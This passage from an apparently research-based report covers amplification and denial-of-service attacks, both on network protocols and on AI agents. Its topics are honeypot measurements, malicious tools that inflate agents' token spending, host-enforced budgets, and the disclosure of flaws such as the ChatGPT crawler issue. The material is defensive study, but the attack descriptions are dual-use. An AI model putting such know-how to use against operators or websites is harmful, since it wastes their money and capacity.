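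Hu and colleagues sent packets that carried the address of their second machine and were set to expire on the way. A router that discards an expired packet usually notifies the apparent sender, so if the notice arrived at the second machine, the router had accepted a forged packet. They excluded routers that genuine packets from the second machine would also pass through, because a forged packet would look legitimate there.

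Of the 7,269 networks measured, 4,460 (61 per cent) let forged packets in, 1,560 blocked them, and the results for the rest were unclear. The open networks yielded about 47 million active addresses and 158,815 machines offering DNS, NTP or SNMP. When tested with forged requests, 141,006 of these machines, in 3,507 networks, sent their answers to the second machine.

This total combines machines with very different amplification factors. About 50,000 of them answered SNMPv3 requests, for which the average factor was 4.5. About 22,000 answered NTP requests, for which the average was 665 among the servers selected for that measurement.

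The count is a minimum, because Hu and colleagues could not test networks behind one that blocks forged packets. It also goes out of date quickly. Only 4.71 per cent of the active addresses they rechecked after a week were still reachable. Many IPv6 addresses belong to phones and other devices that change address often, so server addresses probably stay reachable longer. The number of open networks should be more stable, since a device that gets a new address usually stays in the same network.

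An attacker also needs a network that lets forged packets out. About 26 per cent of IPv6 networks allow this, according to figures Hu and colleagues cite from CAIDA, an internet research centre.

### What decoy servers record

Scans find servers that attackers could use. Amplification honeypots, which are decoy servers that look like usable amplifiers, record some of what attackers actually do. Attackers find the decoys in their own scans and send them forged requests containing the victim's address. The operator limits each decoy's replies so that it adds little to the attack.

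Decoys also receive many harmless scans, so researchers need a rule for what counts as an attack. In the review *SoK*, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) compared the rules of six honeypot projects. One project required at least 100 packets with no pause longer than an hour, while another required five packets with no pause longer than a minute. The projects gave little justification for these numbers.

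Nawrocki and colleagues applied different rules to the same three months of records from decoys run by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They also compared counting each decoy separately with counting all decoys together.

| Rule for an attack | Attacks, each decoy separately | Attacks, all decoys together | Victims, each decoy separately | Victims, all decoys together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 packets, pauses up to 15 minutes | 30.3 million | 6.4 million | 644,000 | 654,000 |
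| At least 100 packets, pauses up to 10 minutes | 12.9 million | 4.4 million | 531,000 | 549,000 |

The highest attack count is about seven times the lowest, although both come from the same packets. If an attacker uses 40 decoys against one victim, the first method counts 40 attacks and the second counts one. The number of victims varies much less, by 15 per cent when each project's own rule and method are used. A stricter rule, which requires at least two decoys to record the attack, gives 45 per cent fewer victims.

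Attack counts from the internet exchange also depend on how an attack is defined. Kopp and colleagues defined an attack as traffic of more than one gigabit per second from at least ten servers using the same protocol. They found 170,042 attacks, counting an attack again each time it fell below the limit and then rose above it again. Grouping the attacks by day and protocol reduced the number to 97,680.

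### Attacks that decoys miss

Researchers have often judged whether they had enough honeypots by checking whether new ones still revealed new victims. In the Cambridge data, the ten most productive honeypots recorded 87 per cent of the NTP victims recorded by the whole platform. Researchers had earlier taken results like this as evidence that honeypots detect nearly all attacks, with one estimate of between 85 and 97 per cent.

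Nawrocki and colleagues show why that conclusion doesn't follow. Attackers often work from lists of amplifiers, and if none of the decoys are on a list, adding more decoys of the same kind may not help. The result also depends on which decoys researchers add first. When decoys were added in random order, the first 20 recorded from 39 to 95 per cent of the platform's NTP victims.

To test directly what share of attacks the decoys detected, the researchers obtained records of attacks on customers of a large denial-of-service protection company. The decoys had detected at most 11 per cent of the attacks that used NTP and 4 per cent of those that used LDAP, a directory protocol. Counting even a single packet as an attack hardly raised these shares, because the decoys had usually received no packets connected with the victims.

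DNS attacks were especially likely to be missing from the honeypots' records, where they made up only 4 per cent of attacks, compared with 60 per cent in the company's records. DNS servers change address often, so attackers have to keep searching and can easily switch to new ones. Honeypots are also unattractive to attackers who want large responses, because operators limit what the honeypots send.

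Attacks that use very many servers are hard to recognise even when they reach a decoy. Nawrocki and colleagues calculate that a five-minute attack of one gigabit per second, spread evenly over all 2.3 million open NTP servers, would send each one about two requests, which none of the rules they checked would count as an attack. The same attack using LDAP, which had only about 8,000 open servers, would send each one about 1,430 requests.

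The company's records are also incomplete, since they cover only its customers, but a honeypot platform that recorded nearly all attacks would have recorded most of these. The comparison at the internet exchange also suggests that honeypots miss many attacks. A commercial honeypot network had recorded only 8.18 per cent of the attacks that Kopp and colleagues observed. Less than 1 per cent of the honeypots' targets appeared in the exchange's data, partly because the exchange's one-gigabit minimum excluded small attacks and scans.

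### Safeguards in public MCP code

An estimate like Leverett and Kaplan's for agents would require the number of agents that attackers can reach, the amplification factor for each one, and the point at which a limit stops the run. Spending limits and call limits would constrain this estimate as upload speeds constrain the network estimate.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such limits in public code for MCP servers and for the software that carries messages between servers and agents. They collected material up to the end of March 2026 and identified 4,535 repositories (online folders that hold a project's code), of which 3,830 contained code their program could scan. The program searched for words and phrases associated with four kinds of limit: input size, request rate, number of turns or tool calls, and spending.

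Only 71 repositories (1.9 per cent) showed any of them. Sixty-seven had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

Manual checks support the scan's classification. Zhang and colleagues confirmed all 20 positive and all 20 negative results they sampled. They then examined another 80 repositories that the scan had classified as having no safeguard and found no real safeguards. If those 80 are typical, the scan could still have missed safeguards in up to about 4 per cent of the negative repositories, or roughly 140. That would be twice as many as it found, but the share of all repositories with a safeguard would remain below 6 per cent.

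The larger problem is that the scan looked for limits in tool servers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should enforce them, because it controls what goes into the next model call and has the user's budget. A tool server normally has no access to the bill, so it isn't surprising that few servers contain a spending limit. In their attack, the tool server is malicious or compromised, so a limit inside it would offer little protection.

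Code in a repository also differs from a running system. One operator may turn a safeguard off or set its limit too high to matter. Another may run a server that has no safeguards behind a separate program that enforces them. The scan also counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a server that thousands of agents use. It shows that safeguards are rare in this kind of code, but 98 per cent is not the share of agents an attacker could exploit. AgentDoS, which found flaws in 16 of 20 agents by running them, gives more direct evidence about a much smaller group.

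### Reported budget overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected cases in which agents used more tokens or money than their operators intended. The cases come from public reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss faults. Khan searched 21 established projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to April 2026. Of the 110, 63 are confirmed incidents. The other 47 are mostly requests for spending limits or statements by developers that a limit was missing or broken.

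One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss. Another spent $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept shortening its own history in a loop. In a third case, a model that monitored an agent's work processed up to 2 million tokens in one call.

Khan sorted all 110 reports into eight groups by cause. The largest are repeated retries (27) and costs that users couldn't see properly (22). No group is for attacks, so the counts don't show how many incidents involved an attacker. The sorting is also uncertain, because two people who did it independently agreed only moderately. They agreed much more closely on whether a report described a fault or requested a feature.

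The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects. As Khan says, it can't show how common they are, because the incidents came from a deliberate search for failures and nobody knows how many runs took place. Sixty-three incidents in a million runs would be a rate a thousand times higher than 63 in a billion. The number of reports rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but agents also became much more popular.

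Khan found no case in which somebody prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. This is weak evidence of how well safeguards work, because people rarely file a fault report when a limit prevents an overrun.

Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, chosen without looking for cost problems, to reduce the bias in the search. Twelve had at least one possible case. This supports the claim that the problem is widespread among projects, but only one person classified these reports, and many still needed a full reading.

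### Attacks on exposed models

Decoys for AI systems are only beginning to appear. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes decoy servers that imitate Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Some owners leave Ollama open to the internet by mistake, which lets anyone use their model for free. One search engine for connected devices listed nearly 20,000 exposed installations, while a study that counted every one seen over almost a year found about 152,000.

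Four decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days between June and September 2026. About 79 per cent were only for information about the server or its models. Another 56,063 were requests to run a model, mostly on trivial tasks such as arithmetic, probably to check whether it worked. Elzer and colleagues also observed attempts to exhaust resources with very long inputs or endless output.

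These were direct requests to a model, so they don't show whether one malicious input could set off a long series of calls by an agent. Because the decoys had no real model behind them, they also couldn't measure how much work a request would have caused. As with network honeypots, each decoy gave only a partial view. About 65 per cent of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8 per cent contacted all of them.

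We found no published measurements of amplification attacks on agents in real use. The amplification factors come from experiments, and we can't estimate the rate of attacks from Khan's incidents. Flesch's report on ChatGPT's crawler documents a real flaw, but his log entries come from his own demonstration.

Such attacks would also be harder to observe with decoys. Network attackers search for amplifiers, so they find honeypots that pose as amplifiers. Someone who plants a malicious tool or web page waits for agents to come to it. A decoy agent would therefore have to visit many tools and pages and compare its resource use with that of normal runs, and it would miss any malicious ones it didn't try.

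## Thresholds and limits

Operators need thresholds to limit how much one task may use before the host stops it, evaluators need them to classify a system as an amplifier, and developers need them to decide whether to release a system or repair a flaw. An operator can set a limit even without data on how often amplification attacks hit agents in real use. The same threshold rarely suits all three purposes. A fivefold increase over normal use may be worth a closer look, but a host that stopped every run at that point would interrupt some legitimate work, and a developer could reasonably ignore the increase on a task that costs a tenth of a cent.

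### What counts as an amplifier

For a network server, the natural cutoff is a factor of 1, because above it the victim receives more than the attacker sent. This cutoff doesn't work for agents, because nearly every working agent would count as an amplifier. The second input of a session normally contains all of the first, so the Cost Amplification Factor (CAF) reaches at least 2 as soon as an agent makes two calls.

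A baseline run is a better reference, but harmless runs vary too. If 5 per cent of them use more than three times the median, one run at that level is weak evidence of an attack. Researchers should therefore report a false-alarm rate with any cutoff.

MITRE's general definition of amplification in CWE, its catalogue of software flaws, sets no numerical threshold. A product has this weakness if an attacker can make it use or produce excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorization. Authorization matters because a large response is harmless if it goes to someone entitled to it.

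### The threefold limit in QUIC

QUIC, a protocol that many websites use, applies the same idea with a number. It runs over UDP, so an attacker can forge the sender's address. Its standard is the IETF's *RFC 9000*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. Until a server has verified a client's address, it may send that address at most three times the data it has received from it. A typical connection begins like this:

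1. The client sends a message with at least 1,200 bytes of payload, adding filler if necessary.
2. The server may now send up to 3,600 bytes to the address on that message.
3. The client uses the server's answer to work out encryption keys, and replies with a message protected by them.
4. The reply shows that somebody at that address received the answer, so the server lifts the limit.

An attacker who forges the source address never sees the server's answer, so they can't send the reply. If NTP servers followed the same threefold limit, Rossow's 8-byte request would bring back at most 24 bytes instead of 44,000.

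A ratio works well here because network attackers use thousands of servers at once. If each server had a fixed allowance in bytes, an attacker could get more traffic by using more servers. With a threefold limit, an attacker who sends 100 megabits per second can direct at most 300 megabits per second at the victim, however many QUIC servers take part. With NTP servers that have the average amplification Rossow measured, the same payload traffic would become about 56 gigabits per second.

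The limit can't be permanent, because a web page is usually far larger than the request for it. After the server verifies the client's address, the data goes to a client that asked for it, and only ordinary congestion control restricts the server. If the client's address changes, for example when a phone moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network, the server has to verify the new one by sending an unpredictable value that the client must return.

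The standard also specifies which bytes to count. In *Count entire datagram for anti-amplification*, Bishop (2020) approved a change to an earlier draft that had counted only the packets a server processed successfully. Servers now count all the payload that arrives for a connection, including packets they discard. This lets them send somewhat more to honest clients, but an attacker still gains at most a factor of 3, because the attacker had to send the discarded packets too.

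This limit can delay connections. iroh's *Address validation tokens*, by developers of networking software, describes a server that reaches the limit while sending data and has to wait for the client's reply. An exchange with the other side of the world then takes 500 milliseconds instead of 250. To avoid this delay, the server can give the client a token during one connection, and the client can use it to prove its address at the start of the next.

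### Four limits enforced by the host

Verifying identity would not help much against the attacks on agents, because they don't depend on a forged address. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit what the session uses. Their host checks four quantities between a tool's result and the next model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

| Limit | What the host checks | Moderate setting |
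|---|---|---|
| Total input | Input tokens | 50,000 per session and 20,000 per turn |
| Growth | Increase from one input to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the increase is also above 2,000 tokens |
| Repeated calls | Tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
| Spending | Cost at listed prices | $0.10 per session |

The spending limit rises from 5 cents in the strict setting to 50 cents in the relaxed one, and the session limit on input rises from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens.

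Zhang and colleagues applied the limits to recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks. All three settings stopped every attack, meaning that a limit took effect and the host would have made no further calls. The growth limit almost always took effect first. In six recordings, one for each type of attack, the moderate limits stopped the sessions after they had cost between 0.8 and 12.8 cents. Without the growth limit, the other limits still stopped all six, but only after 10 to 15 cents. Some of these amounts exceed the 10-cent cap because the host detects the excess only after paying for the turn that caused it.

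Recordings can't show whether the agent could still have finished its task, but live tests give some evidence. The host stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. In a separate live test, the host blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish, though each of those tasks had only four steps.

At its moderate setting, the growth limit raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs (0.19 per cent). The runs covered 210 scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model, and averaged only about three turns, so the rate is weak evidence about long tasks. It also doesn't cover the other three limits.

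Both false alarms came from sessions with a very short first input, which also inflates CAF by making its denominator small. After a first input of 200 tokens, for example, an ordinary search result of 2,200 tokens is an elevenfold increase, although it would cost about a thirtieth of a cent on Mistral Small 4. Zhang and colleagues found that treating every first input as at least 768 tokens would have prevented both. They chose this correction after seeing the errors, so it needs to be tested on new data.

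The corrected growth limit and a plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens both stopped all six types of attack, and neither caused a false alarm in the 1,050 runs. The growth limit acted sooner, after an average of 2.3 turns instead of 4.7, when the attacks had run through 5 per cent of their full extent instead of 26 per cent. However, this relative measure was reliable only after a fixed minimum was added.

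### What fixed limits cost honest users

The moderate limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 runs in a set of legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. In the running example, where the first input has 1,000 tokens and each result adds 500, a session would have processed only 13,500 tokens by then, about a quarter of the session limit.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that it stopped a run for a long series of calls only if the history was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 runs, but the team had used those runs to design it, so this is not an independent test. The spending limit still cut off seven of the 60 runs. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

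To address that, they released the budget in stages. The agent starts with $0.10, and the host raises the limit to $0.13 after 7 of 10 milestones and to $0.16 after all 10. The host checks each milestone itself, so a claim of progress from the model or a tool does not raise the limit. Verified progress is similar to the verified address in QUIC, since both let the system relax a limit based on evidence that an attacker can't simply assert.

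The test used 24 new workflows on Mistral Small 4, with the other three limits turned off.

| Result | Fixed $0.10 limit | Budget released on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Successful workflows | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the limit before finishing | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Total cost divided by successful workflows | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

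The fixed limit reduced the cost of each session, but it interrupted nine workflows, and most of the money spent on those was wasted. Each successful workflow cost about 50% more than it did under the staged budget.

The improvement from 13 to 22 doesn't show that checking progress was necessary. A fixed limit of $0.16 would also have let those 22 runs finish, since it is never tighter than the staged budget. Checking progress has the advantage of stopping a session that makes no progress at about $0.10 instead of $0.16. The test didn't measure this advantage because none of the 24 workflows was under attack.

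The gap may also partly reflect the order of the sessions, since only the fixed limit did worse when it went first. With the staged budget, 11 of 12 workflows succeeded whether it went first or second. In a smaller live test on another provider, the staged budget interrupted none of the 12 workflows, and nine finished. Seven finished when Zhang and colleagues applied the fixed limit to recordings of the same workflows.

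Zhang and colleagues warn operators not to copy their experimental settings. They recommend that providers set an overall limit for each account, companies divide it among their applications, developers define what counts as progress, and users be free to set tighter limits on individual tasks. The tightest limit applies, and nobody can raise a limit set at a higher level.

Measurements from OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Dong and colleagues tested, show the problem with copying these limits. A normal request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 60,600 input tokens and cost 18.7 cents, which would exceed both the moderate session limit and the moderate spending limit without any attack. A normal request to DeepSeek would exceed the session limit but cost less than a cent.

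### Budgets that an agent receives only once

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate token budget for each part of a task. Before the run, the host loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. The agent decides how to carry out a subtask but can't add new ones. Each subtask receives its budget once, and retrying, restarting or replanning doesn't renew it. To decide whether a subtask is finished, the host checks the company's own records, such as the status of an order.

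Before every model call, the host reserves enough tokens for the full input and the longest answer it allows. If the remaining budget doesn't cover this amount, the host doesn't make the call. The host can therefore enforce the limit exactly, whereas the spending limit that Zhang and colleagues tested can overshoot by one turn.

The host must reserve enough tokens for the longest answer it allows, so a subtask's budget has to be larger than its expected use. Suppose a subtask needs two calls, with 2,000 and 4,000 input tokens, and each answer has 500 tokens, for a total of 7,000. If the host allows answers of up to 16,000 tokens, it must reserve 20,000 for the second call, after the first has used 2,500. The subtask then needs a budget of at least 22,500 tokens, more than three times what it will use. The host takes back the unused part after it verifies the result.

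Chen and colleagues estimate these needs from harmless training runs, separately for each model and type of task. They set the reference near the upper end of the observed needs and calculate:

budget = 1.02 × the larger of (reference need, reservation for the first call)

If a subtask uses up its budget or stops making progress, the host can try to rescue it with tokens from a separate recovery pool. The pool holds 10 per cent of the run's total allowance, permits three attempts, and never refills, so an attacker can't gain more resources by causing repeated failures.

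The experiments used 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests in areas such as air travel, retail and banking. The comparison agent had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, the defence made little difference. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76 per cent of the tasks, and token use was 0.2 per cent higher with the defence. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate was 83 per cent without the defence and 86 per cent with it, and token use was 1.4 per cent lower with the defence.

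The next table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen. Each factor is the ratio of an agent's token use under attack to its token use in the clean runs.

| Attack | Tokens, no defence | Tokens, defence | Factor, no defence | Factor, defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 3 points lower |
| Bulky text added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 43%, down from 57% |
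| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 48%, up from 43% |

The defence had by far its largest effect on oversized tool results. Limiting the length of results might achieve much of the same reduction, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such a limit on its own. The false errors hardly raised token use even without a defence, so that experiment provides little evidence of how the budgets would perform against a long loop.

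When the attack added bulky text to the history, the defence reduced token use by 22.5 per cent but also lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the defence and 495,000 with it. The defence would therefore reduce the operator's total bill but not the cost per completed task.

Most of the successes under attack depended on the recovery pool. Averaged over all attack strengths, the defended agent completed 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with the pool and 21 to 31 per cent without it. On average, recovery used only 19 to 39 per cent of the pool's tokens. A host that only stopped runs would have kept costs down but left most tasks unfinished.

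Both this design and the staged budget need a host that can check progress independently. This is practical when the task is to change a booking, because the booking system records the change. It is much harder when a user asks for a literature survey or an explanation of why sales fell. For such tasks, an operator may have to rely on a fixed limit and ask the user before extending it.

### What the published guidance recommends

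OWASP's 2026 list of risks covers these attacks under "unbounded consumption". According to Invicti, OWASP recommends cost controls that account for tokens, spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers, which automatically cut off a run. It considers a limit on the number of requests insufficient on its own, since reasoning models, requests with images or sound, and chains of MCP tools can all make one request very expensive. The first recommendation in OWASP's 2025 entry was to reject inputs above a reasonable size, which does little against a short input that triggers a long run.

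The entry rose from tenth to sixth place in a ranking that, according to Invicti, gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to data on recorded incidents. The rise therefore does not measure how dangerous these attacks are. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

AWS recommends budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. It also suggests slowing an agent down in stages before shutting it off. Microsoft's *TokenOps* similarly argues for counting across a whole run, because most cost controls check only one request at a time and the bill arrives too late to intervene.

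This guidance covers absolute amounts that the operator chooses. The published QUIC standard sets an amplification threshold of three, but it applies to network traffic, and there is no reason the same factor would suit an agent's tokens.

### Deciding whether to release or repair

A limit protects the operator during a run, but deciding whether to repair a flaw depends on all the runs together. In a 2020 essay on web software, the developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss proposed ranking denial-of-service flaws by the attacker's leverage. He would fix a flaw directly if an attacker with very few resources could use it to exhaust a server. He would be more willing to accept the risk if taking down one server cost the attacker thousands of dollars, because the defender could then probably add capacity faster than the attacker could use it up.

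Leverage is a useful first test, but it leaves out the size of the loss and the number of people exposed. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 tasks a month, one in a thousand reaches a malicious tool, and each of those costs an extra 70 cents. The expected loss is $70 a month. A limit that holds the extra cost to 10 cents per task reduces the loss to $10, but saving $60 a month may not justify weeks of engineering. If the same flaw lets the agent send payments, one case could justify the repair whatever the amplification factor is.

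A release threshold based only on CAF would be easy to meet without improving the system. In the ten-call example, lengthening the standing instructions until the first input has 2,250 tokens lowers CAF from 32.5 to 20. The system would then pass a threshold of 20, even though its total rises by 38 per cent, from 32,500 to 45,000 tokens.

A more useful rule would name an amount, a share of runs and a test set, such as "at most 1 per cent of attacked runs may cost more than $1". To support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would need about 300 independent runs, none costing more than $1. The result would apply only to the attacks, tasks and host settings tested, so a developer who later raised the host's call limit would have to repeat the test.

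### Limits on ratios and limits on amounts

A ratio suits QUIC because the server can count the data it received, the attacker's bandwidth is scarce, and the limit holds across any number of servers. Agents rarely meet these conditions. An attacker may be able to reuse a malicious tool description without spending any more resources, and the host often can't tell which part of an input came from an attacker. A ratio also doesn't cap the loss. A rule that allows three times the normal cost permits 3 cents on a 1-cent task and $300 on a $100 task.

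An absolute limit caps the loss without requiring anyone to identify the attacker's contribution. But it is the same for long and short tasks, and a limit in dollars allows a different number of tokens when prices change. If a provider halves its prices, a $0.10 cap allows twice as many tokens, which matters to an operator who is also trying to protect server capacity.

When an agent or crawler can send traffic to outside systems, its operator needs to limit both the amplification per request and the total traffic. A cap on fetches per request would have removed the amplification in ChatGPT's crawler. An attacker could still have sent many requests, but the operator could protect small websites from the total by limiting how often its machines visit any one site, regardless of who sends the requests.

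Absolute limits can also turn a financial loss into an outage. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that uses up a task's budget prevents the task from finishing. An attack can also use up a budget that many users share. If a company allows its agents $100 a day, about 140 attacked sessions at the median price of $0.715 would exhaust it, and every other user would have to wait until the next day. Adding a limit of $0.10 per session would raise the number of sessions needed to about 1,000, which gives the operator more time to notice the attack and remove the tool responsible.

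## Disclosing an amplification flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw first reports it privately to whoever can fix it. The two sides agree on a deadline, commonly ninety days, and the researcher publishes the details when a fix is ready or the deadline passes. If the same flaw affects many companies, a coordination centre can pass the report to all of them.

Amplification complicates disclosure because the party that can fix the flaw may lose nothing by leaving it in place. The owner of a misused NTP server hardly notices the traffic, and the victim can't change the server's settings. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the operator pays for the extra tokens, but the fix may have to come from the developers of the host software, and the model provider earns money from those tokens.

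Publishing amplification factors also helps both defenders and attackers. An administrator with several exposed services can close the one with the highest factor first, and an attacker can use the same factors to decide which servers to look for.

### Public tables and private lists

The US government has published such a ranking since 2014, when US-CERT, its computer emergency team, issued an alert on UDP amplification that listed 11 protocols. By December 2019, the alert, which CISA now publishes, listed 19, with a factor for each. For six of the eight additions, it cites reports of earlier attacks using the protocol, so attackers probably learned little from those entries. Attackers can also measure a factor themselves with a few test requests, which most administrators would never do.

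A list of vulnerable servers is much more useful to an attacker than an amplification factor, because the attacker no longer has to search for the servers. *Exit from Hell?*, by Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, describes a campaign in the winter of 2013–14 to get vulnerable NTP servers repaired. Public advisories explained how to repair the servers, but only trusted recipients, including internet providers and national computer security response teams, received their addresses.

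Kührer and colleagues used the amplification factors to choose which servers to put on the lists. Some NTP servers returned the long list of recent clients that gave NTP its very high factors. Many more answered only a request for their software version, which amplifies traffic about 24-fold. The researchers sent out addresses only for the first group, partly because it was more dangerous and partly to see whether individual notification worked better than public advice.

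| Servers | 15 December 2013 | 24 February 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the client list | 1,651,199 | 126,080 | −92% |
| Answer only the version request | 5,713,593 | 4,676,132 | −18% |

Kührer and colleagues report a drop of 33.9 per cent for all servers that answer version requests, including the first group, which the second row leaves out. The 18 per cent figure is probably too low, because an owner who updated the software might have removed the client list but left the version request working, which would move the server from the first row to the second.

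The comparison suggests that individual notification helped, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Owners of the more dangerous servers had more reason to act even without being notified, especially after a 400-gigabit attack in February 2014. The largest weekly drop, 43.4 per cent, came in a week when the team sent the full list twice and two new public advisories appeared. Kührer and colleagues say they can't prove which measure caused the decline.

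Internet providers were probably responsible for the repair in many cases. In 73 networks, more than 100 vulnerable servers disappeared within a week and none came back. Hundreds of separate owners are unlikely to have acted that fast, so the providers probably started blocking the requests for all their customers.

Results also depended on personal contacts, and the team knew more people at American and European providers than elsewhere. By late February, only 2.6 per cent of the vulnerable servers in the United States remained, compared with 35.1 per cent in France and 47.9 per cent in Taiwan. The United States accounted for about 70 per cent of the total decline, though the number of vulnerable servers in the rest of the world also fell, by roughly 82 per cent.

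NTP was a favourable case because its servers rarely change address. After a week, 94.4 per cent of the NTP amplifiers were still at the same address, compared with 47.5 per cent of open DNS resolvers. A provider that took a week to act on a list of DNS resolvers would find about half the entries out of date.

By June 2014 the number of servers that returned client lists had fallen to 87,463, about 95 per cent below the peak but still nearly three times the number of DNS servers in the attack on Spamhaus. A large drop in the number of amplifiers doesn't reduce the size of possible attacks by the same proportion.

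### The 2024 loop attacks

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow found servers that answer each other's error messages endlessly. They could see which addresses were involved, but often couldn't tell whose software was responsible. Network operators and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that tracks vulnerable machines, helped them identify products.

The three researchers told the affected vendors and a trusted group of network operators about the flaw in December 2023, according to *Loop DoS*, a statement from CISPA, the German research centre where they worked. CISPA estimated that attackers could misuse about 300,000 machines. Rossow said that, as far as the team knew, nobody had yet carried out such an attack, so there was time to prepare fixes before publication.

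The public notice followed on 19 March 2024. *Implementations of UDP-based application protocols are vulnerable to network loops* (2024), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, records when the centre contacted 20 vendors and what they answered. The centre notified 13 of them on 17 January, 62 days before publication. It notified the other seven on the day of publication or later, some as late as July.

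Six vendors confirmed that some of their products had the flaw. CERT/CC lists three as unaffected and 11 as unknown. The six responded in very different ways:

- MikroTik repaired its file-transfer service in a test version and planned to include the repair in later stable versions.
- Broadcom had given a patch to customers who build routers with its software. The owner of a router would still need an update from the manufacturer.
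- Microsoft agreed that an attacker could disrupt a Windows service, and said it would consider a repair for a future version.
- Honeywell and Zyxel found the flaw in products they no longer supported. CERT/CC advises owners of the Zyxel devices to replace them.
- Cisco found one part of the flaw only in two discontinued routers. For the NTP part, it referred to an advisory it had published in 2009.

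Cisco's answer shows that a known flaw can survive for more than 14 years. Some servers still ran the faulty software in 2024, which is partly why attackers could still start NTP loops. CERT/CC's record covers what vendors said but not how many of the 300,000 machines became safe, the kind of change Kührer and colleagues measured with weekly scans.

### How Flesch reported the crawler flaw

One request to OpenAI could make ChatGPT's crawler send many requests to an outside website. OpenAI was clearly responsible for this flaw, but Flesch couldn't get an answer. His advisory, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists the ways he tried to report it.

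| Recipient | Route | Answer, according to Flesch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug-reporting platform BugCrowd | None |
| OpenAI | Published address for security reports | Mailbox no longer in use |
| OpenAI | Employees' pages on GitHub | None |
| OpenAI | Privacy officer | AI-written reply that pointed to a help page |
| OpenAI | Customer support | AI-written reply that pointed to a help page |
| Microsoft, whose servers ran the crawler | Security team, by email | None |
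| Microsoft | Security team, by web form | AI-written reply: "case closed" |
| Microsoft | Azure network operators | None |
| Cloudflare, which runs ChatGPT's gateway | Bug-reporting platform HackerOne | Platform staff closed the report and refused to forward it |

Flesch published the advisory, with working demonstration code, on 10 January 2025, while the flaw was still unpatched. He had found it that same month, so the companies had at most nine days to respond, far less than the three months between the first reports of the loop attacks and their publication. But a longer deadline helps only if somebody reads the report, and two of the nine replies were links to a help page.

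The repair came soon after publication. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) dates the first public note of the repair to 21 January and adds that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had publicly acknowledged the flaw. Publication and the resulting press coverage probably sped up the repair, but for up to 11 days anyone could have used the code against a website whose owner had no part in the dispute. Nearly everything known about the exchange comes from Flesch. CyberScoop asked both companies for comment, but its article contains no reply from either.

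In a Hacker News comment posted as bflesch, he complained that companies treat denial-of-service reports as unimportant. He put the effect at 5,000 requests for each request sent, but the demonstration in his advisory used 50. A company that receives a report needs to know which figures the researcher measured and which are estimates.

### What a severity score leaves out

Flesch gave the crawler flaw a score of 8.6 out of 10 under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. Flesch rated it as easy to exploit over a network, without an account or any action by another user. He rated its effect on availability as high, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity.

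The loop attacks received almost the same ratings, but Tenable's *CVE-2024-2169* (2024) lists their score as 7.5. The ratings differ only in scope, which records whether the harm reaches systems outside the control of the flawed one. Flesch marked the scope as changed because the flaw was in OpenAI's software but would harm somebody else's website. The scope of the loop attacks is marked as unchanged.

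The arithmetic for the two scores is short. Ease of attack contributes 3.89 in both cases. A high effect on availability contributes 3.60 if the scope is unchanged and 3.99 if it is changed, and a changed scope also multiplies the sum by 1.08. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth:

- Loops: 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which gives 7.5
- Crawler: 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51, which gives 8.6

CVSS therefore partly accounts for reflection, through the scope, but has no field for an amplification factor. The crawler flaw would score 8.6 with 50 links per request or with 5,000, unless the difference changed the availability rating. If an evaluator decided that 50 extra requests would only slow a website down, and rated the effect on availability as low, the score would drop to 5.8. His high rating therefore depends on the larger numbers he inferred.

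The ratings can also raise the score. The full set that Flesch linked to includes an optional rating for a victim with a high need for availability. Under the CVSS formula, that rating would raise the score to the maximum of 10, although he reported only the base score of 8.6.

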